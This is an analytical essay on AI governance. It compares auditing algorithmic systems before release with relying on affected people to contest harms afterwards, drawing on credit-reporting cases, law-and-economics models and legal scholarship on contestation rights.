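# Auditing AI systems in advance versus relying on affected people to contest harm

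## The two strategies and the steps by which a failure is caught

People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems can look for misbehavior in two ways. In ex ante auditing, someone examines a system before its release. In ex post contestation, people affected by the system notice a harm, challenge it and obtain a review. US credit reporting law relies heavily on contestation, since it gives consumers the right to dispute information in their files. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, rely on tests before release. The choice of strategy determines who looks for misbehavior, when they look, and what information they have.

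Suppose a lender trains a model on repayment histories and uses it to approve or refuse applicants. One applicant's credit file lists a defaulted loan that belongs to a stranger with a similar name. The model also scores members of one ethnic group a few points lower than their actual repayment justifies. About once in a hundred thousand applications, an unusual combination of entries makes the model produce an absurd result, such as an interest rate many times higher than the applicant's record warrants.

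An applicant whose credit file lists a stranger's loan is best placed to find the error, because she knows which loans she took out. Testing the model before release could not have caught it, because the model may work as intended and the bad record arrived only with her application. If the score is biased, an applicant from the disfavored group sees her own refusal but can't see how the lender treated anyone else, while an analyst with a few thousand applications and the applicants' ethnicity can measure the gap directly. An absurd interest rate will probably not appear in a few thousand test applications, and the applicant learns of it only when the offer arrives. If the error is in her favor, she has no reason to complain.

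The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office has made similar accusations against a real lender. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes the office's settlement with Earnest Operations, which used AI models to decide who got a student loan and on what terms. The office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for one group than for another, whether or not anyone intended them. One input, the average default rate among borrowers from a given college, allegedly made the model more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Earnest also allegedly sent inaccurate adverse action notices, the letters that US law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens the terms because of a credit report. If the allegations are right, both ways of finding the bias failed, because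 the company had not compared outcomes across groups and the applicants received letters that would not have helped them suspect anything.

### What "audit" and "contestation" cover

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. They call an assessment independent when the assessors work separately from the engineers who built the system, even if one company employs both. The definition does not specify when an audit must happen, so it can come before deployment, during a staged release, or after the system is in wide use.

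That looseness causes trouble when people cite "the evidence on audits". European Union law contains both kinds, as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues point out in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024). The AI Act requires a conformity assessment of high-risk systems before they reach the market, and the Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. A yearly audit of a live platform is a periodic audit, meaning a scheduled examination of a system already in use. It is proactive, because nobody has to complain first, but it is not ex ante. Hartmann and colleagues add that audits by researchers, journalists and civil society groups usually happen after deployment.

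Many published audits examine systems already in use. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviewed 62 audit studies of public-facing systems and found that auditors had diagnosed, among other things, discrimination in advertising algorithms and distortion in search. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) reviewed 176 studies of online platforms. These studies are good evidence that outsiders with a systematic method can find faults that no victim has reported, but weaker evidence that they would have found those faults before release, without real users or decisions to examine.

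Some audits of frontier models also take place after release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside experts with access to non-public information to verify developers' safety claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and users' behavior change. So they propose periodic deep assessments, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring. Pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's abilities and behavior before release, is one part of such a program.

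Contestation also has a wide and a narrow sense. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, deploy or govern AI. These cases include lawsuits, complaints to regulators, and employee protests over uses of AI that had not yet hurt anyone. Ex post contestation is narrower because it starts from a harm that has occurred. The affected party need not be a user of the system. In the credit example, the applicant is affected by a model that the lender uses.

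### Which stage a rule governs, and when anyone checks

A rule about how a company builds a model need not be checked while the company is building it. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) therefore distinguish rule timing, the stage of a system's life that a rule governs, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which someone checks compliance. The three stages are before training (ex-ante), after training but before deployment (ex-interim), and after deployment (ex-post). Their "ex-ante" is narrower than in common usage, where ex ante auditing includes examining a finished but unreleased model, which they class as ex-interim scrutiny.

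Applied to the lender, the scheme gives six workable combinations.

| What the rule governs | Check before training | Check after training, before release | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and design ("do not use ethnicity") | Regulator reviews the lender's plan before granting a license | Assessor inspects the finished model's inputs | Regulator inspects the inputs once refusals show a gap |
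| The trained model ("pass a test on sample applicants") | Impossible | Assessor runs the test | Regulator examines the model once harm appears |
| Outcomes ("keep the gap in approvals within a limit") | Impossible | Impossible | Regulator measures the lender's real decisions |

Private complaints and lawsuits mostly belong in the right-hand column, because harm sets them off, but they can also lead to scrutiny of choices made during development. In US discrimination law, for example, a disparity in results opens the case, and the court then asks whether the company had a business justification for the policy that led to it. Gillis and colleagues call the general arrangement conditional scrutiny. The regulator sets a rule for an early stage but inspects closely only if something goes wrong later. They see particular promise in rules on the trained model, which a regulator can test before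 the lender uses it on anyone, though they concede that repeated testing and small internal evaluations can blur the line between development and deployment.

### From an injury to a remedy

Contestation is a series of steps, and it stops at the first one that fails. The best-known account of the early steps comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how an unperceived injury becomes a dispute through three transitions: naming, blaming and claiming. Contesting an AI system also requires a step before naming and several after claiming.

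1. The person learns of the decision. An applicant whom a US lender refuses because of a credit report should get an adverse action notice. A job seeker to whom an advertising system never showed the vacancy gets nothing.

2. The person sees that the decision is wrong. This is naming. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they came to view their condition as a problem.

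3. The person attributes the harm to the system or to whoever runs it. This is blaming, and it requires a belief that someone was at fault and that something might be done. Operators often resist it. Pi and colleagues recount that Air Canada, facing a complaint about misleading answers from its chatbot, argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. A court rejected that argument, but the case remains unresolved.

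4. The person complains to the party responsible and asks for a remedy. This is claiming. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which draws on a set of policy submissions, notes that some people lack the ability or the resources to contest even a decision that affects them significantly.

5. Someone with the power to change the decision gives it a real review. European data protection law grants a right to contest an automated decision and to obtain human intervention, as *Designing for Contestation* (2021) explains. In practice a review can be close to empty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, examined dispute handling at Equifax, one of the nationwide companies that compile credit files. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax processed about 765,000 disputes a month. It usually passed them to the furnisher, the company that had supplied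 the disputed information, and in the vast majority of disputes it accepted the furnisher's answer without any review.

6. The person obtains a remedy, and the remedy lasts. Equifax had inadequate safeguards against the return of errors it had already deleted. If a debt changed hands, the new collector could submit the same wrong entry and it could reappear in the file.

7. The operator fixes the cause for everyone else. In Arkansas, where an algorithm set home-care hours for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a system-wide audit. The state dropped the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry. Equifax, the CFPB found, had no process for considering whether a particular furnisher had systemic problems when it handled individual disputes.

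Felstiner and colleagues held that only a small fraction of injuries ever become disputes and that most of the loss happens early, because people do not perceive the injury, perceive it but blame no one, or complain to friends but never to the party responsible. Their article offers a framework but few measurements of its own, so the size of the loss in any given field still has to be measured. They illustrated the risk of counting complaints with an imagined population in which radiation gives 30 percent of people cancer but only 10 percent know that they are sick. A researcher who started from claims would miss at least two-thirds of the injuries. They also suspected that social position affects who gets through the early steps. If so, cheaper courts and better appeal forms mainly help people who already know that someone wronged them.

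Even after people win in court, the remedy can stall. Idaho cut the benefits of some Medicaid recipients using a budgeting formula and, when they sued, claimed the formula was a trade secret. According to Pi and colleagues, the recipients then argued instead that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement. Fourteen years into the dispute, Idaho had still not fully put the replacement in place.

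### From a suspicion to a finding

An auditor has fewer steps to complete: choose what to test, obtain access, run the test, judge the result against a standard, and get someone to act on it. Birhane and colleagues divide the work similarly into discovering harms, identifying standards, analyzing performance, and communicating the results.

Choosing what to test plays the same role in an audit as naming the harm does for a victim. Someone has to think of comparing ethnic groups before anyone can find the lender's bias. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where testers left out this comparison. The US government's standards institute regularly tested commercial facial recognition systems, but before 2019 it did not measure differences between demographic groups. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to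 be misidentified. The institute had access and technical skill, but outside researchers had to raise the question of demographic differences.

An auditor can have too little access even when the company itself hired the auditor. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit. Raji and colleagues report that the auditor reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

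An auditor needs a standard to judge whether a measurement shows a problem. Suppose the lender approves 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The lender would pass if this rule were applied to lending, since 50 is more than four-fifths of 60, but it could fail a stricter standard. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to replace the question "Is there bias?" with a narrower one, such as whether a platform violates a particular provision of housing law.

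Somebody then has to act on the findings, and many audits end without effect at this step. Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of the audits they studied led to the accountability the auditors wanted. The available tools fit this pattern. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) surveyed 390 tools for AI auditing and counted 116 for analyzing performance, 43 for discovering harms and 2 for communicating results. Auditors are thus best equipped for the middle of the process. At the start, they have to guess where to look, while a victim with a wrong record does not. At the end, they depend on the same operator that a complainant has to persuade.

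### What makes a failure easy or hard to find

How far either chain gets depends on the failure. Five properties do most of the work.

The victim must first be able to see the harm, since otherwise nobody complains. Between March 17 and April 6, 2022, a coding error caused Equifax to send lenders wrong credit scores. The changes did not appear on credit reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What Equifax's credit score errors mean for consumers* (2022), so an applicant who checked her report carefully would have found nothing to dispute. Equifax discovered the error itself, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. The size of the harm is still disputed. Equifax has said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores changed by 25 points or more, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026),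 while lawyers for the consumers put the number of people with wrongly lowered scores at about 4 million, according to Kiplinger.

Frequency is the share of uses in which the failure occurs, and it largely determines whether a test of a given size will include an example. The lender's bias affects every applicant from one group, so it will appear in a modest sample, but the absurd interest rate may not appear until the model has been in use for months.

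Concentration is the degree to which a failure falls on one group. A concentrated failure produces a difference between groups that an analyst can find, even when the harm to each member is too small or ambiguous for that person to notice. Errors spread evenly across the population produce no such difference.

Delay is the time between the system's output and the appearance of harm. Asbestosis, for example, took years to appear after exposure. When the delay is long, an operator can repeat the failure many times before anyone complains, and by the time the harm appears, the victim may not connect it with its cause.

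Reversibility is how far a later remedy can restore what the victim lost. A lender can refund excess interest, and Pennsylvania's attorney general hoped that lenders and insurers would refund people they had overcharged because of the Equifax error. A refund helps less when a wrong score has made someone lose a house purchase, and no remedy can undo nights spent in jail after a false facial recognition match. When harm is hard to reverse, a complaint may still protect other people, but it can do little to restore what the person complaining has lost.

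## The case for examining systems before release

Compensation cannot undo every harm, and the prospect of paying it may not make a company careful beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) asked when that prospect is enough. He compared liability, under which a company acts as it sees fit and pays for the harm it does, with regulation, under which it must meet a safety standard. In his analysis, the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay in full, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

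Suing for damages is one way to contest harm after it happens, and auditing a system before release is one way to check that a company meets a standard. Contestation and auditing don't correspond exactly to lawsuits and standards, since regulators can also inspect a system after release and many people who dispute a decision only want it corrected. But where even the threat of damages is too weak to make a developer careful, a complaints procedure will probably be weaker.

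### Shavell's four conditions applied to AI

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns two of the conditions into a formula. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The socially optimal spending minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, instead minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), because it cannot pay more than it owns and pays nothing if nobody sues. If a model could do $100 million of damage, its developer owns $20 million, and half of such accidents lead to a suit, the developer will take the care appropriate to a harm of $10 million.

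A lender can easily afford to put right a wrongly refused loan, but an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out. After human extinction, there would be nobody left to sue. Because developers may be unable to pay for such harm, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) argues for safety regulation in advance. Another possible remedy, proposed on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is to make frontier AI firms share residual liability, on the model of the US state associations that pay the claims of failed insurers. This would enlarge the pool of money for compensation, but it would not help with a disaster whose damages exceeded the pool.

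Companies escape lawsuits when a harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many people. Both are true of the lender that scores one ethnic group a few points too low. In theory, courts can make up for missing lawsuits by increasing awards. If victims sue in only one case in ten, Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, would have the court award ten times the harm. But a $30 million harm would then require a $300 million award, so liability works only if the company can pay far more than the harm it caused. Shavell also describes a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm and would prevent it entirely. If each victim's loss is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues and the company has no reason to take the precaution.

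One argument for liability is that an AI developer usually knows its model and its customers better than any official does. A regulator that cannot see each company's circumstances has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's model, the best such standard suits a company of average risk, so it is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. People who favor testing in advance reply that a developer learns some of the important facts only by testing, and may prefer not to test. Massachusetts accused Earnest of failing to do such testing. The regulator may also know things that companies don't. After testing twenty lenders' models, for example, it might recognize inputs that tend to stand in for ethnicity. Shavell extends his model to this situation and finds that regulation can correct for companies' underestimating a risk.

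Administrative costs also tend to favor liability, because the legal system spends money only after harm occurs, while a regulator must check companies that would never have hurt anyone. Shavell returned to this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). But litigation is expensive once it starts. By the estimates he cites, administrative costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. With software, the cost of examining a model once can also be spread over a million later decisions.

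Spreading the cost over many decisions helps large companies most, so critics fear that mandatory audits would entrench incumbents. A $200,000 audit adds 20 cents per application for a lender with a million applicants and $20 for a lender with 10,000. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing: First Steps Towards the Effective Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, expect audits to speed up development across the industry by earning public trust. Even if they are right, the small lender may not benefit. A better answer to the critics is to match the depth of the audit to the risk, or to inspect closely only when results look bad. Liability can also favor incumbents if lawmakers require companies to hold a minimum level of assets so that they can pay damages.

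Shavell concluded that society usually does best with both regulation and liability. Companies must meet a standard and remain liable for any harm they do. Because liability makes many of them more careful than the standard requires, the regulator can set the standard lower than it otherwise would. Liability adds nothing only when companies are very likely to escape suit or very unlikely to be able to pay. Catastrophic harm from AI is the clearest candidate for that exception, and a loan refusal is a much weaker one.

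### Testing a model before it acts

Shavell wrote about accidents in general, and Gillis and colleagues add an argument specific to algorithms. A loan officer's way of deciding exists mostly in her head, and often nobody can fully describe it before she starts making decisions. But because a trained model is a mathematical object, a regulator can run it on any set of applicants, including applicants in a hypothetical recession, before it has refused anyone a loan.

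In their illustration, a lender chooses between a risky model, which lends to many people, and a conservative one, which lends only to very safe borrowers. The risky model is worth 6 to the lender and 5 to the regulator if the economy does well, but 2 and −1 if it does badly, because marginal borrowers cannot repay. The conservative model is worth 4 to the lender in good times and 1 in bad, and 2 to the regulator either way. The lender therefore always prefers the risky model, while the regulator prefers it only when good times are likely enough.

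A quarter of the time, the training data show that bad times are certain. In the remaining cases, good times have a two-thirds chance, and the risky model is worth 3 to the regulator on average, compared with 2 for the conservative model. Inspecting the model and its data costs the regulator c, and the other checks are free. The expected results under five regimes are as follows.

| Regime | Regulator | Lender |
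|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky model before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty whenever results are bad | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit of the trained model before release | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Audit of the trained model only after bad results | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The ban fails because it rules out the risky model even when the data support it. The heavy penalty, which leaves the lender with −6, also fails because the lender can't control the economy, so it avoids risk even when the regulator would like it to lend. An audit lets the regulator distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. The regulator allows the risky model when the data are favorable and requires the conservative one when they are not. It gains from doing so as long as the audit costs less than 0.75.

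The last row weakens the case for examining every system before release. If the regulator audits only after bad results, the lender makes the same choices because it expects to be caught, and the regulator pays for an audit only a quarter of the time. The example therefore supports rules about the trained model more strongly than it supports checking compliance in advance. Checking in advance is worth the extra money when waiting would allow too much harm, or when later punishment cannot be severe enough to deter, which is where Shavell's question about ability to pay applies.

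The advantage of auditing can disappear. If a milder penalty cut the lender's profit to zero after bad results, the lender would choose the risky model only when the data were favorable, and the regulator would get its 2.75 without an audit. This works because unfavorable data make bad times certain. If good times could still follow, the lender might still choose the risky model. More generally, Gillis and colleagues think that penalties based on outcomes may suffice when the training data closely resemble the conditions of use and the penalties are effective. An audit also fails if the regulator receives a description of the model that is too crude to distinguish risky lending from conservative lending.

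A more basic limitation of the example is that both sides know in advance what might happen and how likely it is. Real systems encounter situations that nobody listed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes this the main objection to governance in advance. It argues that AI systems develop unexpected behavior, keep learning from new data and perform differently in different settings, so even a sophisticated list of risks will miss harms that appear only in use.

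Some of these surprises are easier to foresee than they seem. In 2023 a poll generated by Microsoft's software appeared beside a Guardian article about a woman's death, asking readers to guess how she had died. Microsoft then switched off such polls for all news articles. Farley and Lansang use the episode to argue for audits, and a tester could plausibly have found the problem by running the poll generator on an ordinary day's news, including reports of deaths. The tester would not have needed to predict the exact failure, only to use a realistic sample of the articles the software would process. Testers can collect such a sample for a tool with one job, but the objection still largely holds for a general-purpose model, because users find new uses for it after release.

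### Harms that victims cannot see

The best-known case of harm that victims had almost no way to suspect comes from US health care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that helped choose patients for a program of extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost and treated high costs as a sign of great need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that, at the hospital they studied, removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

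A patient whom the software passed over would perhaps have noticed that no nurse called, but nothing else. The researchers had internal data on almost 50,000 patients and could compare scores with illnesses. They also worked with the developer on a remedy and found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 percent. A successful complaint might have won one patient a place in the program, but it would not have changed the prediction target.

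The researchers found this bias after deployment, while the software was influencing care. The case is therefore direct evidence for systematic comparison by people with access to the data, but only indirect evidence for testing before release. Because the comparison relied on past costs and diagnoses, a developer could have made a similar one with historical records before selling the software, but might not have thought to. A test of how well the software predicted costs would have revealed little wrong, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

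An audit is thus only as good as the standard behind it, and vague standards are one of the main complaints against AI audits. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that an audit without a clear standard gives false assurance. It calls this audit-washing, where a company takes credit for scrutiny without having done the work. One remedy is to write a precise standard first, such as "patients with the same score must be about equally sick, whatever their race", but this works less well for diffuse harms. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that rules built around measurable risk suit problems such as algorithmic bias but do little about echo chambers or the loss of trusted sources of information. It is hard to say what score a chatbot would need on those harms before release.

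### Who does the work of looking

Fairness is another reason to test systems before release. A rejected loan applicant who suspects bias has to find other applicants, persuade them to share their records and pay someone to analyze them, while the lender already has the records and the analysts. Relying on complaints leaves the job to people who have just been refused money and would have to spend more on it than the lender would. Those with the least time and savings are the most likely to give up, and anyone who persists pays for information that benefits every other applicant. Mandatory testing moves the cost to the company that profits from the system, and the company can spread it over all its customers.

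Relying on auditors creates a new problem if the company chooses and pays them. According to the German Marshall Fund, Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had violated federal wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so a good result may mean little. Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit had a different weakness. Its outside auditors were independent enough to criticize the company severely, but nobody could make Facebook act on their findings, and the company said it would not make every change they asked for. Neither review tested an AI model before release, but the same two problems would arise if a developer hired its own testers and could ignore their findings.

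Farley and Lansang propose that the law require audits, that professional auditors conduct them against set standards, and that the government oversee the auditors. This design, borrowed from financial auditing, addresses both failures in principle. Google's assessor would have had an outside standard to apply, and Facebook could not have treated the findings as advice. But it is still a proposal, and a regulator that depends on the industry for expertise could also become too friendly with it.

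A weak audit can do harm if passing it protects the company from later claims, and the German Marshall Fund notes that audits can serve as a condition of immunity from liability. Lawmakers need not grant that immunity. In Shavell's combined system, a company that has met the standard still pays when it hurts someone, so a developer with enough assets to lose would want its auditors to find faults before they cause harm.

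## The case for relying on affected people to contest decisions

A lender whose model has passed every audit can still refuse an applicant because it mistook a stranger's debt for hers, and the audit gives her nobody to report the error to. She knows something about her case that no tester knows, and people who favor contestation think somebody owes her an answer. They also expect companies to start looking for their own mistakes if they have to answer such people and sometimes compensate them.

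### The right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) noted that US proposals for regulating AI had converged on impact assessments and audits, which cover whole systems, and had largely ignored calls for individual rights. They want people to be able to contest significant AI decisions by governments and companies, and describe this right as an addition to audits and other rules for whole systems.

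Supporters of contestation draw on due process, the principle that a government must follow fair procedures before it takes something from someone. Hearing from an applicant who was refused credit makes the decision more accurate, because she can point out, for example, that a loan on her record isn't hers. It respects her dignity, because the lender has to treat her as a person who may have something to say. It also makes the lender accountable, because it has to defend the refusal with a reason it is willing to state.

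US law already holds governments to this principle. According to *Contestability and Law*, the Supreme Court's ruling in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) means the state can't stop welfare payments without due process, which requires letting recipients challenge the decision. *Challenging the Machine* applies the same reasoning to agencies that use AI to deny veterans' benefits or calculate a disabled person's medical needs, and stresses that people must receive a notice they can understand. The constitutional guarantee doesn't bind private lenders, so Kaminski and Urban have to argue for a new right to contest a lender's decisions.

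Audits could in principle defeat the argument from accuracy, because hearing applicants would correct very little if testing and better records eliminated nearly all errors. The argument from dignity would still hold, since a lender may owe a hearing even to someone it was right to refuse. Whether such a hearing is worth the time and money depends on values as well as error rates.

Kaminski and Urban use four existing regimes as models. They sort the regimes by whether the law sets detailed rules or a broad standard, and by whether it mainly prescribes a procedure or also gives people a substantive right to a particular result.

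| | Mainly a procedure | Also a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | US notice-and-takedown system for online copyright | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| Broad standard | EU right to contest automated decisions | EU "right to be forgotten" |

Under notice-and-takedown, a copyright owner notifies a website, the website removes the material, and the uploader can send a counter-notice to have it restored. The Fair Credit Billing Act lets a cardholder dispute a charge in writing. The card company must then investigate by a deadline and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Under the right to be forgotten, a person can ask a search engine to remove links about her, and the company weighs her privacy against the public's interest in the information. The EU right to contest automated decisions comes closest to what Kaminski and Urban want for AI, but regulators had given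 companies little guidance on how to honor it.

Detailed rules suit a company that makes thousands of decisions a day, because it can follow them cheaply and a regulator can easily tell when it hasn't. But they can also produce bad results quickly. For example, a website that avoids liability by removing material promptly has little reason to check whether a copyright claim is true. A broad standard can accommodate unusual cases, but it lets a company such as a lender decide what counts as a fair hearing.

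### Police patrols and fire alarms

Another argument for contestation comes from political science and does not depend on rights. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that the US Congress, which seemed to put little effort into checking on federal agencies, was overseeing them by a method that took less work. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of an agency's actions on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", the method Congress favored, they set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain about an agency, and they step in when someone does. In these terms, an audit is a kind of police patrol and a credit dispute is a kind of fire alarm.

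Routine inspection covers only a sample of conduct and spends much of its effort on conduct that hurts nobody. Complainants search for harm at their own expense and direct legislators to specific problems. Complaints also help when a law has vague goals. A legislature that demands "fair" lending may not know what it means until a refused borrower objects to a particular practice. An auditor who needs a precise standard could learn from such objections.

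Some of these advantages benefit legislators more than the public. Legislators earn gratitude when they solve a voter's problem, but not when they find a violation that no one had noticed. Someone also still has to look for violations, and that work now falls to the people who were harmed.

Complainants may also exaggerate or lie. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models a legislator who can spend resources investigating an agency herself or listen to someone better informed who may want to mislead her. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994), a comment on that model, lists what can make such a source credible: it has spent effort or resources, it faces a penalty for lying, or it is known to want the same outcome as the legislator.

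Lowering the cost of complaining therefore brings forward more people with good complaints, but the reviewer learns less from each complaint. Suppose filing takes $50 worth of a refused applicant's time and winning is worth $200 to her. She files only if she thinks her chance of winning is better than one in four, so the reviewer learns something from the fact that she filed. If filing costs $5, she files at any chance above one in forty. Bawn adds that Congress can lower the cost for particular groups. A legislature that gives rejected tenants a short online form and rejected borrowers a twelve-page one partly decides whose problems it will hear about.

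A complaint is also useless if nobody responds to it. Equifax, for example, rarely gave the disputes it received a real review. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists knew far less about when individual legislators intervene than about the procedures that let people complain.

### Making companies pay for harm

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues that a company has more reason to respond to complaints if ignoring them costs it money. Kretschmer and colleagues wrote while EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, the draft of which required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". They objected that nobody can tell whether data are free of errors without already knowing the truth, and that even perfect data become outdated as the world changes. They also expected companies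 to find ways around rules set in advance.

Under their alternative, a company whose system breaks the law must fix it, which requires knowing what data went in and how to retrain the model. The regulator doesn't have to tell the company how to keep records or search for faults. Liability depends on the source of the problem and on whether the system keeps changing after release. The developer is liable if a country redesigns its license plates and a parking garage's camera stops reading them, but the garage is liable if a driver gets in with a fake plate. For a continually updated chatbot, the developer and the company offering it would share liability for manipulation by users, and the developer could not use a contract to shift its share onto its customers.

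Kretschmer and colleagues would replace most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems with this duty to correct unlawful results quickly, although they accept that society may want to ban some uses of AI. Their proposal would do little to deter a company that victims are unlikely to sue or that could not pay damages, a weakness Shavell identified in liability generally.

Victims of AI harm have additional reasons not to sue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* recounts how an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the question of which country's courts and laws would apply. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient can probably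 sue the local company, but the model developer's responsibility is unsettled. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence from providers of high-risk systems and made it easier to prove that a provider's fault caused the harm, but the EU never adopted it.

### When human review adds errors

Even a company that takes every complaint seriously may make things worse if its reviewers make worse decisions than its model. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, replaced a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes with human judgment, which found them at a far lower rate. The legal scholar Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), uses the case to question whether people should have a right to a human decision. Huq considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate,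 let people take part and hear reasons, remedy some defect in how machines decide, or prevent wider social harm. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right, and that people would usually do better with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that they could enforce in court.

Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a lender's model refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer corrects 80 percent of the wrong refusals she sees, but she also overturns 10 percent of the correct ones. If she reviews all 1,000, she fixes 40 errors and makes 95 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 105.

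The total number of errors falls, however, if she reviews only contested refusals and the wrongly refused applicants are more likely to contest. Suppose 40 of them do, along with 100 of the others. She now fixes 32 errors and makes 10, leaving 28. With these rates, review helps whenever more than one in nine contested refusals is wrong. So Huq's objection is much stronger against having a human decide every case than against letting people choose which cases a human looks at again. But applicants need some way to tell whether their refusal was wrong. An applicant who sees a stranger's loan in her file has good grounds to contest. If she only suspects bias, she may be no more likely to be right than anyone else, and then a fallible reviewer can still do more harm than good.

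A calibration test can't replace complaints from people whose records are wrong. In the usual statistical sense, a model is calibrated if about 10 percent of the people it gives a 10 percent risk of default do default. Suppose 1,000 people have that score and 100 of them default, but ten of the 1,000 have a stranger's loan on file and a true risk of only 2 percent. The other 990 default at a slightly higher rate, about 10.1 percent, so the model passes the test even though it gives those ten people a score five times their true risk. Huq retells a real case of this kind from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman seeking federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

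Huq and the supporters of contestation disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Huq's right is a way to contest decisions, since people can enforce it in court, but it concerns the quality of the model. Kaminski and Urban also want applicants to be able to dispute their own results. They recognize the risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's answer too much. A reviewer with that bias would introduce few new errors but would also correct few of the machine's.

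### An explanation is not yet evidence

To persuade such a reviewer, an applicant needs evidence. Stewart argues in *Beyond Explanation* (2026) that most rules on automated decisions give her only an explanation. If a lender tells her that she had "insufficient credit history", she knows the reason but can't check whether the lender assessed her history correctly, compare herself with similar applicants, or find out whether a correction would have changed the decision.

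Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people without it in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Among people with evidence, over 90 percent succeeded whether the explanation was detailed, vague or missing, while all four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

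These figures do not show that giving everyone evidence would raise success rates to 93 percent, and Stewart acknowledges this. Lawyers turn away clients whose cases they can't prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is also a sign of a good case.

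Evidence is also not enough if the law doesn't recognize the claim. Six cases against online platforms failed even though Stewart coded the plaintiffs as having full access. Stewart attributes all six losses to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. That explanation is too simple for at least one case, Twitter v. Taamneh, where the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the platforms aided a terrorist attack.

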